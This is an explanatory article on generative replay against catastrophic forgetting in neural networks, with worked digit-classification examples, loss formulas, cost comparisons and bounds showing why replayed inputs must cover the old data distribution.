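# Generative replay against catastrophic forgetting: why the replayed inputs must cover the old data

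## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how does replay prevent it?

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. A network that has learned to recognise one set of objects and then trains on a second set will usually handle the second well and the first badly, sometimes no better than chance. The field of continual learning tries to train one model on a sequence of tasks without this loss. Replay, one of the oldest remedies, mixes examples representing the earlier tasks into the training on each new task. These can be stored real examples or, in generative replay, artificial ones from a second model that has learned to imitate the old data. The case for generative replay depends on whether the artificial inputs have to cover the whole range of the old ones, and whether they do so better than a few stored originals.

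### Why new training overwrites old behaviour

A classifier for handwritten digits provides a simple example. Researchers usually take the images from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 small greyscale training images, about 6,000 for each digit. They split it into five tasks of two digits each, for example 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network has ten output units, one per digit, and converts their raw scores into probabilities. For an image $x$ whose correct digit is $o$, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(o \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights, so the loss is small when the correct digit gets a high probability. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss on the current batch of images.

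During the second task every batch holds only 2s and 3s. The loss has no term for images of 0 or 1, so a weight change can ruin the network's accuracy on those images without raising the loss. Such changes are common because the network uses the same weights for all the digits. This is clearest in the output layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of a wrong digit equals the probability that the network gives that digit, which is always positive. Gradient descent therefore pushes down the scores for 0 and 1 on every image of the second task. Some of the weights it changes affect the scores on almost any image, so the scores for 0 and 1 also fall on images of 0 and 1. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes the effect geometrically, as updates to the output layer pulling the existing decision boundaries towards the new classes.

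In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that training a network on a new task can make it rapidly lose what it learned before. Their network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a 1, then the 17 that involve a 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they stood at 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none right. People forget more gradually when they learn a second list of word pairs after a first. Early researchers had expected only mild interference in networks. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Ratcliff (1990),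 in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that had to recognise items they had studied, and none of the modified networks in that paper solved the problem.

Larger modern networks still forget. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on English, mathematics, code and German in turn, and the loss on the earlier kinds of text rose. They saw the same pattern in an image classifier and in a network for controlling a robot arm. They also traced the forgetting to particular weight changes, where new and old learning were competing for the same parts of the weights. In each weight matrix, they identified the directions that training had moved outside the range typical of a random matrix, then undid the part of a later task's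 changes that involved those directions. This worsened performance on the task just learned, as expected, but lowered the loss on an earlier task in 16 of 18 comparisons.

A network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both if the batches mix them, as van de Ven and colleagues point out in their chapter, so the forgetting is not usually caused by a lack of capacity. Capacity does set a limit in extreme cases. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that small language models trained close to saturation could not learn new text without forgetting some of the old.

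A fall in accuracy does not prove that the knowledge is gone. French reports early experiments in which a network that seemed to have lost everything relearned it very quickly, though later work found that not all forgetting was so shallow. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on facts about invented people and then on facts about new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and only later declined permanently. "Forgetting" is therefore best understood as a claim about behaviour. Marek and colleagues define it as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. A training loss can penalise that change directly if the earlier data, or a substitute for it, is available.

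### Three settings and two reference points

How severe the forgetting appears depends on what the network must do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings, which the digit classifier can illustrate. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task an image comes from, so it only has to decide, for instance, whether an image from the second task is a 2 or a 3. In domain-incremental learning, it is not told the task and does not need to be, because every task has the same possible answers, such as even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must identify which of the ten digits an image shows, so it has to tell apart classes from all tasks. The settings differ on the output side. In all three, the input distribution (how often each kind of input occurs, apart from its label) shifts from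 task to task, as De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019) explain in *A continual learning survey*.

Researchers judge methods between two reference points. The lower one is plain sequential training, with each task's data used once its turn comes and then dropped. The upper one is joint training, on all tasks' real data at once. For the split digits, van de Ven and colleagues measured these final accuracies, averaged over the five tasks:

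| Setting | What the network must answer | Plain sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of these two digits? | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | Even or odd? | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 19.89% | 98.17% |

Plain sequential training preserved almost nothing from the earlier tasks in the class-incremental or even-or-odd setting. A network that gets the last pair of digits right and everything else wrong scores about 20%, which is almost exactly the class-incremental result. On even-or-odd, a network that gets the last pair right and guesses on the other four pairs scores about 60%. The task-incremental figure is much higher, and in that setting keeping a separate network for each task avoids forgetting altogether, since the task's identity determines which network to use.

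### Why 1 and 2 are hard to tell apart

Class-incremental learning has a second difficulty, which would remain even if the network forgot nothing. In the first task, a network can tell 0s from 1s by checking whether the digit encloses a hole. Most 2s, like 1s, have no hole, so a network that relies on this feature can't use it to tell them apart. In the second task, the network learns features that separate 2s from 3s. No training step includes both 1s and 2s, so none rewards a feature that separates them.

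Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, prove that the loss of a classifier with $N$ classes breaks up into the losses of $N(N-1)/2$ classifiers, one for each pair of classes. Ten digits make 45 pairs. Training on five tasks of two digits each covers only five of those pairs, and the other 40 never enter any loss. Khademi Nori and Kim call the result task confusion and argue that it should not be classed as forgetting, because the network never learned to tell those pairs apart. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) calls it inter-task confusion but lists it among the causes of forgetting. Protecting what the network already knows cannot prevent this confusion.

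*Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) gives a four-point example in which a classifier forgets even though its old weights are frozen. Each input is a pair of numbers, each class has a weight vector, and the classifier picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the input. In the first task, class 0 has the point (−1, 1) and class 1 has (1, 1). The weight vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0) separate them. Those two vectors are then frozen while the classifier learns the second task, where class 2 has the point (0, −2) and class 3 has (−3, −2). The vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3) separate these two correctly. But the old point (−1, 1) now scores 1 for its own class and 4 for class 3, and the old point (1, 1) scores 1 for its own class and 3 for class 2. Both old points are therefore assigned to new classes, although the old weights haven't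 changed. The old points were no longer available during the second task to reveal the error.

Tests by van de Ven and colleagues are consistent with the algebra. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks, reached 99.06% accuracy on the split digits in the task-incremental setting but only 20.64% in the class-incremental setting, barely above plain sequential training. The researchers suspect that this second setting may require either replay, which lets the network compare 1s with 2s during training, or a classifier that builds a separate template for each class and compares them at test time.

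### Two places to get old examples

Replay puts the missing term back into the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = w\,L_{\text{current}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The first part is the loss on the new task's data, and the second is the loss on examples that stand in for the earlier tasks. The weight $w$ sets the balance between them. Van de Ven and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of tasks so far, so at the fifth pair of digits the new images get a fifth of the weight and the replayed ones get four fifths. If the replayed examples were a perfect substitute for the old data, training on this loss would amount to joint training.

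The replayed examples can be real ones from earlier tasks, stored in a memory buffer (experience replay), or they can come from a generative model (generative replay). *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) called the model that produces inputs the generator and the model that performs the tasks the solver, and these names are still used.

A buffer is simpler than a generator, so the case for a generator rests largely on reasons to avoid a buffer. Shin and colleagues point out that a buffer takes up memory and that storing and reusing past data is not always possible. De Lange and colleagues add that privacy rules may limit how long data can be kept. Marek and colleagues write that the original training data for language models is often "massive, proprietary, or unavailable".

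Saving storage is a weak reason to use a generator when the images are small. The buffer in the experiments by van de Ven and colleagues held 100 images per digit, which is less than a megabyte at one byte per pixel. Their generator for the same digits had roughly a million weights, or about four megabytes at four bytes each. With larger inputs or longer histories, the generator can take less space than the buffer. Privacy is a better reason, but only to the extent that the generator does not reproduce individual training examples. Loss of access to the old data is the strongest of the three reasons, although someone still has to train the generator while that data is available, just as someone has to fill the buffer. A generator has the clear advantage when rules forbid keeping the data, or when the originals are gone and a model that can imitate them already exists.

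### Generators and targets

The variational autoencoder is one of three kinds of generator that recur in work on generative replay. Its encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, with some randomness added, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Training also keeps the lists close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that decoding a random draw from that distribution produces a new image.

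A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained together. The discriminator learns to tell real inputs from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce inputs that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator can succeed at this without producing some kinds of input at all, a failure called mode collapse.

A diffusion model learns to remove varying amounts of noise added to real images. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps.

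In the usual form of generative replay, all of these supply only the input. The old copy of the solver provides the target output, and the input and target together make a pseudo-sample. The target can be hard, meaning a single label, or soft, meaning the old network's full set of probabilities. In an example from *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018), the hard target for a picture is just "dog", while the soft target gives 0.9 to dog, 0.1 to cat and almost nothing to cow and car, so it also records that this dog looks somewhat like a cat.

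The extra information can substantially reduce errors. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a small network trained on MNIST in the ordinary way made 146 test errors. When it was also trained to match a larger network's soft targets, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. The experiment flattened the soft targets by dividing the raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This makes the small probabilities easier to learn from.

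Van de Ven and colleagues used hard targets in the standard version of generative replay and soft targets in a more elaborate variant. In either case, the old solver returns an output for any input of the right size, whether it is a clean image of a 1, a smudge or random static. The solver can therefore label as many inputs as needed, but someone still has to choose which inputs to give it.

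## How does generative replay work, step by step?

Shin and colleagues use the term "scholar" for a generator paired with a solver. Each new scholar learns the current task from real data and all earlier tasks from the previous scholar. Shin and colleagues note that the idea also appears in 2016 work by Mocanu and colleagues, who trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of generative network, to reproduce past inputs.

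### One round of training

When task $i$ arrives, the real data for the earlier tasks are gone. The trainer still has the old generator, $G_{i-1}$, and the old solver, whose weights are $\theta_{i-1}$. The round then goes as follows:

1. Freeze the old generator and the old solver.
2. Draw inputs $x'$ from the old generator.
3. Run each $x'$ through the old solver and keep the output as its target, which completes the pseudo-sample.
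4. Mix the pseudo-samples with the real input-target pairs of the new task.
5. Train a new solver on the mixed pairs.
6. Train a new generator on the inputs in the mix, without the targets.
7. Discard the real data and the old models, and start the next round with the new ones.

The first task has no earlier data to replay, so both models learn it from real data alone. Without step 6, the generator would keep producing images from task 1 but none from task 2, and nothing would protect task 2 while the models learn task 3. Shin and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, but the procedure works with any kind of generator.

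The new solver's training loss is

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big]$$

Here $D_i$ is the new task's data, $S(x;\theta)$ is the output of a solver with weights $\theta$, $L$ measures the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The mixing ratio $r$ is the weight on the new task, the same quantity as $w$ in the general replay loss. The trainer would really like a low loss on real data from every task, which Shin and colleagues write as the test loss:

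$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{past}}}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big]$$

The training loss and the test loss have identical terms for the new task. For the old tasks, the training loss uses inputs from the old generator and targets from the old solver, while the test loss uses inputs and targets from the real past data, $D_{\text{past}}$.

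### Two rounds with the digits

van de Ven and Tolias (2018), in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, give concrete settings for the five pairs of digits. Their generator is a variational autoencoder. Each training step uses 128 real images from the current task and, from the second task on, 128 replayed ones. Each task lasts 2,000 steps.

After the first task, the solver can tell 0 from 1 and the generator can draw both. During the second task, each step combines 128 real images of 2s and 3s with 128 images from the frozen generator, which should be about half 0s and half 1s. The frozen solver labels the generated images, using only the labels 0 and 1. When it supplies soft targets, the probabilities for 2 and 3 are set to zero. The new solver's loss gives equal weight to the real and replayed images. The new generator trains on a similar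 mix and learns to draw all four digits.

That generator is then frozen for the third task. Each step now uses 128 real images of 4s and 5s and 128 generated images, about 32 for each digit from 0 to 3. The replayed 0s and 1s come from a generator that was trained on an earlier generator's versions of those digits, so errors can build up. Their labels likewise come from a solver that was trained on an earlier solver's labels.

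| Task | New digits | Replayed images per old digit, per step | Weight on the new task's loss | Weight on the replay loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 64 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 32 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 6 and 7 | about 21 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 8 and 9 | 16 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

The loss weights make up for the shrinking number of images per old digit. In the fifth task, a replayed image counts four times as much as a real one, so 16 images of a 0 carry the same weight as 64 images of an 8. Each of the five tasks then contributes a fifth of the total weight. The training signal for the old digits is still noisier, because each step estimates their loss from fewer images.

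### Two early tests

Shin and colleagues first checked whether one scholar could train another when there was no new task to learn. The first solver learned all ten digits from the real MNIST images. A second scholar started from scratch and learned only from the first one's pseudo-samples, a third learned from the second, and so on. The five solvers scored 98.81%, 98.64%, 98.58%, 98.53% and 98.56% on the real test images. On the 10,000 test images, the first solver made about 119 errors and the fifth made about 144.

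Pseudo-samples alone can therefore pass on almost everything a solver needs to classify these digits, even after four handovers. Every later scholar started from scratch, so leftover knowledge in the weights can't explain the result. But every round included all ten digits and no new task, so the test could not reveal interference between tasks or a bad balance between old and new data. MNIST is also easy to classify and to imitate.

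In another experiment, the solver learned MNIST and then SVHN, which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and a second run reversed the order. Both datasets have the same ten classes, so this is domain-incremental learning. Shin and colleagues compared generative replay with no replay and with "exact replay", which uses the real past images but still takes the targets from the old solver. Without replay, accuracy on the first dataset fell steeply, although accuracy on the second was slightly higher than with replay. Generative replay preserved accuracy on the first dataset and did no worse than exact replay.

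Exact replay and generative replay both use the old solver for targets, so comparing them isolates the effect of the inputs. Here the generated images worked as well as the real ones. But there were only two tasks, so the generator that supplied the replay had learned entirely from real images. The experiment did not test a generator that had learned from earlier replay. The solver also did not have to tell old classes from new ones.

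The sequence of five digit pairs tests both. Generative replay performed nearly as well as exact replay, while random noise labelled by the old solver did not prevent forgetting. Performance dropped somewhat when Shin and colleagues split SVHN the same way, and they acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the generator's quality.

### Choosing which class to replay

A basic generator turns random numbers into an image, and the trainer cannot choose which digit it produces. The digits appear in the same proportions as in the generator's training data, and those proportions can drift badly over several rounds. Suppose replayed images always make up half of each round's training data. After two tasks, each pair of digits accounts for half of the generator's output. After three, the newest pair accounts for half and the two older pairs for a quarter each. After five, only a sixteenth of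 the output shows a 0 or a 1, while half shows an 8 or a 9.

Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Replay*, give a general rule for each task's share of the mix. If replay has a constant share $\lambda$, a task that the generator learned from real data $m$ updates ago keeps a share of $\lambda^m(1-\lambda)$, except the first task, which keeps $\lambda^{K-1}$ after $K$ tasks. To give every task the same share, the replay share must be $k/(k+1)$ when $k$ tasks have come before. The loss weights of van de Ven and Tolias match this replay share.

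Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues (2018) observed this drift in *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* when they taught a network ten classes one at a time. With a constant number of replayed samples per task, the oldest classes became very rare in the generator's output. One remedy is to generate more samples with every task. The other is conditional generation, in which the generator also takes a class label as input. The trainer can then divide a fixed total of $N$ samples equally among the $t$ old classes, requesting $N/t$ of each, even as classes accumulate. The requested class also serves as a hard target, so the old solver no longer has to label the samples.

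Lesort and colleagues found that unconditional generators did slightly better than conditional ones when the number of generated samples grew with the number of tasks, but conditional generators did better with a tenth as many samples. The main advantage of conditional generation is that it can keep the classes balanced with few samples.

*Memory Replay GANs* (Wu, Herranz and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger difference. The researchers taught generators one digit at a time, then measured how often a classifier trained on real images recognised the intended digit in the generated ones. After ten digits, the recognition rate on MNIST was 97.00% for their conditional generator and 85.40% for an unconditional one whose labels came from a separate classifier. On SVHN the rates were 66.50% and 47.28%, compared with 84.82% for a generator trained on all the digits together. Wu and colleagues credit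 both better balance and more reliable labels, but the comparison does not separate the two.

A conditional generator can still produce mislabeled images. If it is given the label 4 and draws something closer to a 9, the image is used in training as a 4. Requesting equal numbers of each class also doesn't preserve variety within a class. A generator that has lost the ability to draw slanted 1s will still produce the requested number of 1s, but they will be upright.

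### What the generator costs

A reviewer for NIPS 2017, where the method was published, argued that a generator makes sense only if it needs much less memory than the examples. Generators can meet this condition. In *Continual Learning of New Sound Classes Using Generative Replay*, Wang, Subakan and colleagues (2019) used a generator for a sound classifier that had fewer than 480,000 weights, equivalent to about 3.5% of the training data.

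Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes*, applied generative replay to a detector of faked faces. They report that the generator takes a fixed 38.2 MB and each stored image takes 0.3 MB, so the generator takes less space than a buffer of more than about 127 images. But the 38.2 MB appears to cover only the small sets of extra weights that they train for each domain, not the much larger diffusion model that those weights modify.

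The generator also needs further training with every new task, which often takes longer than training the solver. Wang and colleagues trained their generator for 1,700 passes through each task's data and their classifier for 300. Shen and colleagues spent 1.06 hours training the generator, in addition to 1.31 hours for the detector. In the digit experiments, generative replay took roughly twice as long as synaptic intelligence, a method that protects important weights and needs no generator. Merging the generator and the solver into one network nearly halved the training time in most of those experiments.

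Drawing the samples takes time too. A variational autoencoder or an adversarial generator makes an image in a single pass, but a diffusion model runs its network once for every denoising step. Palma and colleagues give an example in which a closely related type of model needs 20 network evaluations per sample. Sampling doesn't have to take up most of the total time, though. Timings from Shen and colleagues work out to about 0.04 seconds per image, or about seven minutes for 10,000 images.

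The computation per round can grow with the number of tasks if the trainer generates a full artificial dataset for every old task. Suppose ten classes arrive one at a time, with $N$ real images each. The second round then needs $N$ generated images, the third $2N$, and the tenth $9N$. The whole sequence needs $45N$ generated images, compared with $10N$ real ones.

A fixed number of replayed images per step avoids this growth, and the number can be small. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020), one replayed digit for every 128 new ones was enough to beat all the methods without replay in the class-incremental setting. This worked because both models continued from their old weights. The solver could already recognise the old digits when each round began, so replay only had to stop it from forgetting them.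 When van de Ven and colleagues reset the weights before each task, the network had to learn the old digits again, and small amounts of replay no longer gave comparable results.

All of these costs fall on training. Once training is over, the solver runs alone and at its usual speed.

### When does generative replay equal joint training?

According to Shin and colleagues, generative replay performs as well as joint training on all the real data, provided the generator recovers the input distribution. They also describe the quality of the generator as the only constraint on performance. Their two loss formulas show that this is not quite enough. Write $\ell(x,t)$ for the new solver's loss on input $x$ with target $t$, and $S_{\text{old}}$ for the old solver. Adding and subtracting the loss under exact replay splits the difference between the training and test losses into two parts:

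$$\frac{L_{\text{train}}-L_{\text{test}}}{1-r} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{G_{i-1}}[\ell(x',S_{\text{old}}(x'))]-\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{past}}}[\ell(x,S_{\text{old}}(x))]}_{\text{error from the inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{past}}}[\ell(x,S_{\text{old}}(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{past}}}[\ell(x,y)]}_{\text{error from the targets}}$$

A perfect generator removes the input error but not the target error. If the old solver labels some 7s as 1s, the new solver learns those wrong labels as if they were correct, whereas joint training would use the true labels.

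With hard targets, the target error disappears only if the old solver labels every old input correctly. Some inputs are also ambiguous. If six in ten people who write a certain squiggle mean a 1 and the others mean a 7, the hard target is always 1. Soft targets can preserve the ambiguity. With the usual logarithmic loss, they give the same average loss as the real labels if the old solver's probabilities match the true ones, here 0.6 and 0.4.

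Exact replay also takes its targets from the old solver, so the upper limit that Shin and colleagues used already includes the error in those targets. Generative replay could match that limit and still fall short of joint training. Van de Ven and Tolias compared generative replay with joint training on the five pairs of digits. In the class-incremental setting, generative replay reached 91.24% with hard targets and 91.84% with soft ones, against 97.93% for joint training. They weighted the losses to treat the tasks equally, so most of the gap probably comes from poor images, or from wrong labels on images that were hard to read. In the easier task-incremental setting, generative replay scored almost as high as joint training, at 99.47% against 99.64%.

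Face-forgery detection is a difficult case for generative replay because the detector has to separate real photographs from generated ones, and a replayed "real" face is itself generated. Shen and colleagues tested four replay generators whose images were about equally close to the originals by a standard measure. Detection was worse when the replay generator resembled the one that made the forgeries, because the replayed "real" faces then carried the same traces as the fakes. A generator's images can therefore be close to the old inputs overall but wrong in the details that determine the label.

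Replay must also mix the tasks in the right proportions. The loss formulas don't show this condition because $r$ appears in both. Shin and colleagues want to minimise the loss over all tasks without favouring any. For tasks of equal size, this requires $r = 1/i$ in round $i$. If $r$ were still one half in the fifth round, 8s and 9s would make up half of the loss even with perfect images and perfect labels. Another NIPS reviewer asked what ratio the experiments used and whether it needed tuning for different tasks. The paper describes the ratio only as depending on the desired importance of the new task.

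Equal weights may not be the best choice when the generator is poor. Palma and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, two classes at a time. They scored the generators by the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Generative replay with equal weight for every task scored 92.4, worse than the 51.2 for training with no replay. When they instead tuned the weights on held-out real images from old and new tasks, replay got less than its equal share and the score improved to 43.3. This tuning needs some real images from the old tasks, which a trainer who has lost the old data will not have.

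## Why does it matter where the replayed inputs lie?

The replay loss depends on the new network's answers only at the replayed inputs, so its answers elsewhere can change without raising that loss. Anthony Robins developed this view of replay in the 1990s, treating the old network as a function whose values replay fixes at a set of points. Whether that protects the old task depends on where the points lie and on how freely the network can change between them.

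### How replay loss limits old loss

Let $P$ be the distribution of the old inputs and $Q$ that of the replayed ones. For an input $x$, let $\ell(x)$ be the new network's loss when the target is the old network's output. Training lowers $L_Q$, the average of $\ell$ over replayed inputs, but the goal is to lower $L_P$, the average over old inputs. The difference between $L_P$ and $L_Q$ is the error due to the inputs, as described in the earlier comparison with joint training.

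Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and $M$. Then

$$|L_P - L_Q| \le M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where the total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The worst case has a loss of $M$ wherever old inputs are denser than replayed ones and a loss of 0 everywhere else. The bound suits error rates, for which $M = 1$. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so it would need a cap.

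A different bound compares densities. If $P$ is nowhere more than $C$ times as dense as $Q$, then

$$L_P = \int \ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx \;\le\; C\int \ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx = C\,L_Q$$

Suppose half the old digits are 0s and half are 1s, and a generator draws both perfectly but produces a 1 only a tenth of the time. The total variation distance is 0.4 and $C$ is 5. If the new network disagrees with the old one on 1% of the replayed images, the first bound allows disagreement on up to 41% of the old images, and the second on only 5%. The networks disagree on exactly 5% of the old images if all their disagreements are on 1s.

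If the generator never draws a 1, no finite $C$ exists, and the replay loss can be zero while the network gets every 1 wrong. In general, if $Q$ misses a region that holds a share $p$ of the old data, the old loss can still be $pM$ when the replay loss is zero. Drawing more samples from the same generator doesn't help, because none of them will fall in the missing region. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) reports a related failure in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Some devices had few or unbalanced examples of a task, and replay methods lost accuracy even with larger replay budgets.

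The density bound requires $Q$ to cover $P$, but $Q$ may also include other inputs. If half the replayed inputs follow $P$ and half lie entirely elsewhere, $C$ is 2, so zero replay loss still guarantees zero old loss. The extra inputs take up training effort, and some may conflict with the new task.

Neither bound explains why a small buffer of real images works. Two photographs are almost never identical, so a finite buffer has a total variation distance of essentially 1 from the distribution it came from. Yet Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, cite evidence that networks memorise the buffer perfectly and still do well on other old inputs. A likely reason is that networks treat similar inputs similarly. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs, then

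$$|L_P - L_Q| \le K \cdot W_1(P,Q)$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the replayed inputs would have to move to turn $Q$ into $P$. A stored 1 then also protects 1s that differ from it by a few pixels. The guarantee is weak if $K$ is large, as it can be in a deep network.

How close $Q$ must be to $P$ also depends on the model. *Task-Free Continual Learning via Online Discrepancy Distance Learning* (2022) bounds the loss on old data with a discrepancy distance, which counts a difference between two distributions only if it can affect the loss of models of the chosen kind. For a very simple model, this distance can be zero even when $P$ and $Q$ share no inputs. *Lifelong Infinite Mixture Model Based on Knowledge-Driven Dirichlet Process* (2021) applies the same distance to generated samples, whose errors add up over successive tasks.

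### A linear example

Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. The old weights are $w = (2, 0)$, and the old task contains only the input (1, 0), for which the old model outputs 2. The new task contains only the input (1, 1), with target 5. Many weight vectors fit this example, and gradient descent on the squared error, started from the old weights, ends at the one nearest to them. The old model supplies the target for each replayed input.

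| Replayed input | Replay target | Final weights | Output for (1, 0), formerly 2 | Output for (1, 1), target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (3.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 3) | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (7, 0) | 14 | (2, 3) | 2 | 5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 0 | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |

Replaying the old input preserves the old answer, because the first weight has to stay at 2 and only the second can change to fit the new data. Replaying (0, 1) instead holds the second weight at 0, so the first has to rise to 5. The replay loss is then zero, but the error on the old input is 3, twice what it would be without replay.

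The input (7, 0) never occurred in the old task, and its total variation distance from (1, 0) is 1. It still works perfectly, because a linear model that gives the old output for (7, 0) must also give the old output for (1, 0). More generally, if training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the output for $x$ changes by $\Delta \cdot x$. With squared error, the two losses are

$$L_P = \Delta^\top \Sigma_P\, \Delta, \qquad L_Q = \Delta^\top \Sigma_Q\, \Delta$$

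where $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the averages of $xx^\top$ over old and replayed inputs. For a linear model, covering the old data therefore means covering the directions in which the old inputs lie. An exact match between the distributions is more than the model needs.

Replaying both (1, 0) and (0, 1) constrains the model too much. The new input (1, 1) is their sum, so a model that preserves both old outputs must output 2 for it and can't learn the correct output, 5. Least squares with all three inputs weighted equally gives the model weights (3, 1), which are off by exactly 1 on each input. Replay that covers every direction prevents any new learning unless the trainer accepts some loss on the replayed inputs.

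An uncovered direction can cause forgetting even when the replayed data are real. *Equivariant Experience Replay for Continual Learning in Imaging Inverse Problems* (2026) studies networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. The original images are unavailable, so a simple replay loss measures only how well a reconstruction reproduces the stored measurements. Errors that the measuring device can't detect don't change this loss, however large they become. The paper proves that a different replay loss bounds the error on past tasks. The proof assumes that transformations such as rotations leave the distribution of images unchanged, and that the transformed measurements together cover what a single measurement misses. The bound gets tighter as this coverage improves.

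### What changes in a nonlinear network

Replaying (7, 0) with target 14 no longer keeps the answer for (1, 0) at the correct 2 if the linear model also uses the square of the first input number, with an old weight of 0. The weights on the number and on its square can change in ways that cancel at 7 but not at 1. Gradient descent from the old weights now gives about 3.26 for (1, 0), which is still better than the 4 it would reach without replay. Replaying (1, 0) itself still keeps the answer at 2.

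Extra flexibility also makes new learning easier. Suppose the added feature is instead the product of the two input numbers. The weights (2, 0, 3) then preserve the old outputs for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and give 5 for (1, 1). The earlier conflict arose because a linear model's output for (1, 1) has to equal the sum of its outputs for the other two inputs. A flexible network has an unavoidable conflict only when replay and the new task pair different answers with the same input, or with inputs the network can't easily tell apart.

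A flexible network therefore needs replayed inputs closer to the old ones, but it can learn more without changing its outputs on the old ones. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues point out in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) that results for linear regression also apply to deep networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights move so little that the output changes almost linearly with them. Each input's direction is then the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, and replay protects an old input if its gradient is a linear combination of the gradients at the replayed inputs. Networks that learn new features during training leave this regime. Even so, Lin, Ju and colleagues report in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) that their linear findings on task similarity and task order, which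 concerned training without replay, carried over to deep networks trained on real data.

Leaving out part of the old data can make a large robot-control model forget more. *RECALL* (2026) trained such a model on new recordings for some tasks while replaying different selections of old data. With replay from LIBERO-10, a benchmark suite of manipulation tasks, the model succeeded in 90.0% of trials on tasks outside the new recordings. When replay included only examples relevant to the newly recorded tasks, success fell to 83.6%. Adding elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changes to important weights, did not reliably reverse this drop. Across all tasks, success was 72.4% with replay of all the old data and 68.6% with replay of LIBERO-10, a difference that was not statistically significant. The forgetting was far from catastrophic, since the model kept most of its ability on the tasks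 that replay left out. A gap in the replayed data allows forgetting in that region, but the amount depends on how training changes the weights.

The same condition applies to a KL penalty, a training term that discourages changes from the old model's output probabilities. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds a language model's forgetting by the size of these changes on partial texts that the old model would produce for the earlier task. Applying the penalty to text from the current task prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old.

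For a model that generates data, leaving out the old region has a more drastic effect. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, consider a model that gives a total probability $\beta$ to old outputs and $1-\beta$ to new ones. When the two kinds of output don't overlap, ordinary training on new data alone adds the term

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

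to the loss. This is smallest at $\beta = 0$, so training removes the old outputs entirely, even if the model could already produce them perfectly. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data is old, the best value of $\beta$ is exactly $\lambda$. The researchers prove matching results for two overlapping bell-curve distributions with the same spread.

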